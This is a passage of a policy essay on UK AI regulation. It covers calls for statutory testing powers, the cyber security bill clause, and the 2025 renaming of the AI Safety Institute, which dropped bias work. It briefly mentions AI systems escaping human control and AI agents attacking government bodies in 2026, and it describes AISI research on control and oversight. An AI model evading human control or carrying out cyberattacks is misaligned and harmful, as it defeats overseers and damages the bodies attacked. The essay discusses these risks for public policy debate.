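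The Joint Committee on Human Rights largely agreed with Birtwistle. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. It also said that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so, which is very close to what Birtwistle had told the committee. The committee had heard from many other witnesses too, so its conclusions can't be attributed to him alone. In the same month, peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

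### The clause in the cyber security bill

In October 2026 the government looked at a narrower option, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords and was meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to use the Bill against AI cyberattacks and loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses.

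In his speech that day, Narayan compared the government's task with that of the first factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He meant that laws need capable institutions to be effective. The comparison supports Birtwistle's argument at least as much, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI's testers still need companies' permission for access.

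The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. After consulting industry, ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation, the rules they make under an Act.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that didn't comply. The government would reach developers through their customers, because the Bill could treat both a model and its developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used the model.

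This would give ministers some of what Ada wanted. They could demand tests of a model used in an essential service, but would not have a general power to approve models before release. Energy companies and hospitals will probably use most of the leading models eventually, so the clause could cover many of them after they had gone on sale. As Smith describes it, the powers would belong to the government. AISI might do the testing, but it would not gain the independence the Tony Blair Institute had recommended.

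Smith objected that Parliament would barely get to examine these powers. The government had added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, so Monday 26 October was probably the only real chance to debate it. This is a fair complaint about such broad powers, especially when ministers plan to write the details afterwards.

### Could a law cost Britain its access?

On 18 November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for going further. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including no statutory powers for model access, no requirement to prove safety before release and no powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee anybody will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It wanted the government, accountable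 to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, whose department the committee scrutinises, rejected much of this less than three weeks later. He told the BBC on 6 December that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. Constantin also relayed a Financial Times report that Reynolds thought a legal duty to test models independently before release would be counter-productive. Reynolds argued that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away.

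The committee had already written that no single approach would be enough, and it wanted an international convention on AI safety alongside domestic law. It also acknowledged that American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, a point Ada had made in 2024.

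Reynolds's worry is still reasonable, since a company could decide that 70 million customers were not worth the trouble. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with the United States. The figure for the EU, which has a comprehensive AI law, was 11%. If the law explains all of the difference, it affected about one release in 25. That is a real harm, but a much smaller one than losing access to frontier models altogether. A British approval system could still cause longer delays than the EU's rules, because the EU doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's permission before each release.

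Britain might lose access even without a law. According to the Oxford Martin School, the Commons science committee warned in July 2026 that the UK might not be able to count even on its allies for access. That autumn, the White House interrupted AISI's testing at a time when no British law required the testing.

Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with his own government's clause. The clause would not create a general duty to test models before release, so the two are technically compatible. But if foreign developers would rather leave Britain than accept its rules, a power to inspect them anywhere in the world and punish those that refuse could also drive them away. Ministers evidently thought that risk worth taking to protect power stations and hospitals.

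The danger also depends heavily on which power Parliament grants. A company that already lets AISI test its models would have little reason to leave Britain if a law required it to continue. But it might well launch late in Britain, or not at all, if a regulator could delay its product for months.

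## The 2025 renaming and the dispute over what safety covers

A legal right to test models helps only with the dangers that somebody tests for, and ministers can change which dangers are tested for without asking Parliament. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed this on 14 February 2025, when he told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

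The UK government said in a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that AISI would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Most of the dispute arose from the government's statement that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

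Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He still included one risk that does not require a criminal or hostile state, saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, though it would share the results with allies and not with the public. He reassured companies that the testing was "not a barrier to market access", a fairly clear rejection of Ada's request nine months earlier for AISI to have the power to block releases.

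Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that an AI system is trustworthy. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, he said the new name better reflected the priorities AISI's staff had "always focussed on".

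### Birtwistle's objection

Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* printed Birtwistle's fullest response, which began with the AI Action Summit in Paris. Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration there. The government said this was partly because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Birtwistle said that, after the refusal to sign, the government appeared to be pivoting from "safety" to "national security", and that AISI might now concentrate on "a far narrower set of concerns and risks".

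He put the two events side by side but didn't say that one had caused the other. Rachovitsa goes further in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, arguing that Britain was aligning itself with new American priorities. The United States did drop "safety" from the name of its own institute that June. The timing is consistent with her argument, but it doesn't show that Washington had any say in AISI's new name.

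Birtwistle called national security an "essential duty" of any government and fast action on criminal misuse "laudable", but he was "deeply concerned" that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias in AI applications. He also wanted somebody to study AI's wider effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He said the government had previously committed to tackling a range of harms to people and society through AISI, and that it was unclear "if there's still a plan to meaningfully address them".

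Kyle's letter did not answer that question very well. The two programmes he named may help people who build or buy AI tools look for bias. As he described them, neither makes anyone responsible for testing a frontier model for bias before release. AISI was well placed to do that because it already had access to the models.

Both men also claimed public support. Kyle wrote that the change brought AISI "into line with public expectations", while Birtwistle called it "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Neither cited a survey to support this. The polling Birtwistle later gave to Parliament suggests that people want AI regulated, but it doesn't show whether they want AISI to look for bias.

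Birtwistle also warned of a "real risk" that inaction on bias would turn people against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. The Dutch one was presumably the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority, using a risk-scoring system, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from migrant families. The affair illustrates the harm he had in mind but is a poor example of what Britain lost in February 2025, because the Dutch system was far simpler than a frontier model and AISI would probably never have tested anything like it.

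### What counts as a safety problem

In AISI's founding document in 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined AI safety broadly, as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. The department defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, such as an attempt to steal a model. Kyle used "security" in a third sense, mainly to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI.

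The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that in everyday English, safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. The difference matters most for harms that nobody intends. Suppose a recruitment company builds a CV-sorting tool on a frontier model, and the model scores applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower. Nobody has attacked the system, and no single rejection looks wrong, so the problem only becomes visible when someone compares thousands of applications. If many employers use tools built on the same model, the same people will lose out almost everywhere they apply.

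Birtwistle wants AI safety to include this kind of structural harm as well as misuse and individual failures. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which he said was clear about the established harms of bias and discrimination. Kyle cited the same report for its warning that dangers might come from AI models themselves, not only from people misusing them. But according to Rachovitsa, the report classes both bias and loss of control as malfunctions. The report therefore gave Kyle no reason to drop bias while keeping loss of control.

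He did have reasons. AISI was supposed to study the most serious risks, and a biological attack could kill far more people than a biased recruitment tool. AISI has limited staff and has to choose, so this is a sensible argument for giving bias less attention.

Kyle's argument that scientists shouldn't make political decisions is weaker. Researchers can give a model identical CVs under different names and count how often the scores differ without taking a political position. Deciding how much difference is acceptable is political, but so is deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and AISI still measures how much help models give. His argument is stronger for freedom of speech, where people disagree about what a tester should even count.

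Birtwistle applies the same broad idea of safety to cyberattacks. In 2026, AI agents attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. That October, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reported him as saying that such hacks happen because humans develop and deploy software, "regardless of intent". He held the developers and deployers responsible because only they could have changed the outcome. If intent matters so little, the lack of an attacker is no reason to drop a harm from AISI's remit.

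### Had AISI always been about security?

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, defended the new name by saying the body's focus "from the start has been on security". In an interview that Brooksl reported, Kyle similarly said he wanted to be honest with the public "about the work we're actually doing".

This is wrong about what AISI was set up to do. The founding document set out four priorities for its early evaluations: abilities that could help malicious users, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Under societal impacts, ministers listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination", along with privacy harms and damage to democracy. They suggested AISI might develop ways to search training data for bias, and named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organisations whose work it would build on. Sunak had said AISI would explore all the risks, "from social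 harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

Hogarth was closer to the truth about what AISI's staff spent their time on. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the government was "doubling down" on AISI's existing focus on "narrow AI risk". She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that promoted good uses of the technology. She was therefore criticising Kyle from the opposite side to Birtwistle, but she agreed that the focus was already narrow. Rachovitsa, however, includes effects on society among the things AISI had tested. AISI probably did some work on these effects but never made it its main business.

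Birtwistle's complaint about broken commitments still holds up, despite Kyle's promise that AISI's work "won't change". If staff had been working on bias, the work did change. If they hadn't, two governments in a row had failed to do something that ministers promised in 2023, and Kyle had now cancelled the promise. The complaint is weaker on jobs and the environment, because neither was among the evaluation priorities of 2023.

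Some observers cared less about the name. In MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, Brad Carson, president of the American campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". He thought safety and security went hand in hand.

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was more worried, but about the security work itself (Khlaaf 2025). AISI was going to work with defence scientists just as the big AI companies were moving into national security. She feared that officials would check the companies' systems superficially "under the banner of security" and declare them fit for military use too early. She wanted independent evaluation, "insulated from industry partnerships". The press release on the renaming also announced a partnership between the government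 and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. This shows why she was concerned, although a different government unit had negotiated the partnership.

### AISI's work since the renaming

AISI still works on safety in the ordinary sense, not only on crime and defence. That includes the risk of an AI system escaping human control without any criminal being involved. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes AISI's first grant fund under the new name, which offered up to £200,000 per project for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI systems under human oversight. AISI also started a research project on AI behaviour and control with its Canadian counterpart, Amazon and Anthropic, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In late November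 2026 AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Carson hoped the work would continue, and on the most extreme risks it largely has.

AISI still studies at least one social harm, persuasion. Its home page features a study, published in *Science*, in which its researchers ran large-scale experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds. Ministers had listed persuasion twice in 2023, as a tool for malicious users and as a harm to society, which may be why the work survived. A hostile government could use a persuasive chatbot to influence an election, so research on persuasion is much easier to justify as security work than research on the biased recruitment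 tool.

Bias and inequality have received less attention. Rachovitsa found that AISI's public materials had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", a term she called obscure, and no longer mentioned "unequal outcomes". She thought its new research agenda left "little leeway" even for work on resilience and human influence. Her claim that AISI now focuses only on security risks is overstated, since it also researches control and persuasion.

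AISI's recent publications, though, lean heavily towards hacking and AI agents. In one, it compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed ones. The best open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This is useful to anyone defending a computer network, but such a test would not show whether a model marks down people's CVs because of their names.

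### What a narrow remit would do to legal powers

If Parliament gave AISI the right to test every frontier model but left its remit unchanged, AISI's staff would test whether Heron, the invented model, could help with hacking or biological weapons, and look for signs that it might escape human control. They wouldn't check whether it treats job applicants fairly. The separate regulator that Ada now proposes could have the power to block Heron over discrimination, but it would have no test results to act on unless somebody else did the testing.

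The government's recent legal plans have the same gap. When the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that ministers might use the cyber security bill against AI risks, it mentioned no similar measure on discrimination. A month earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights acknowledged that the government was reducing some risks, "especially around national security", but described serious harms elsewhere. Its examples included systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The government's reply, due by 14 November, had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The letter's signatories feared that the government "systematically overlooks" the effects of AI on human rights.

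AISI could not fix most of this even with its old remit. A prison's profiling system need not involve a frontier model, and people who know how prisons work are best placed to check it. AISI's natural role would be to catch biases that start in a frontier model and spread to the products built on it.

Giving AISI that job would take a decision by ministers or Parliament. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want AISI to support Britain's private AI-testing companies, say that going beyond security research would need "a conscious political decision" to widen its mandate. If Parliament wrote a duty to test for discrimination into an Act, a later minister could not drop that work in a speech, as Kyle did. But an Act could also fix the present remit in law, which would make it harder for Birtwistle to get bias restored.
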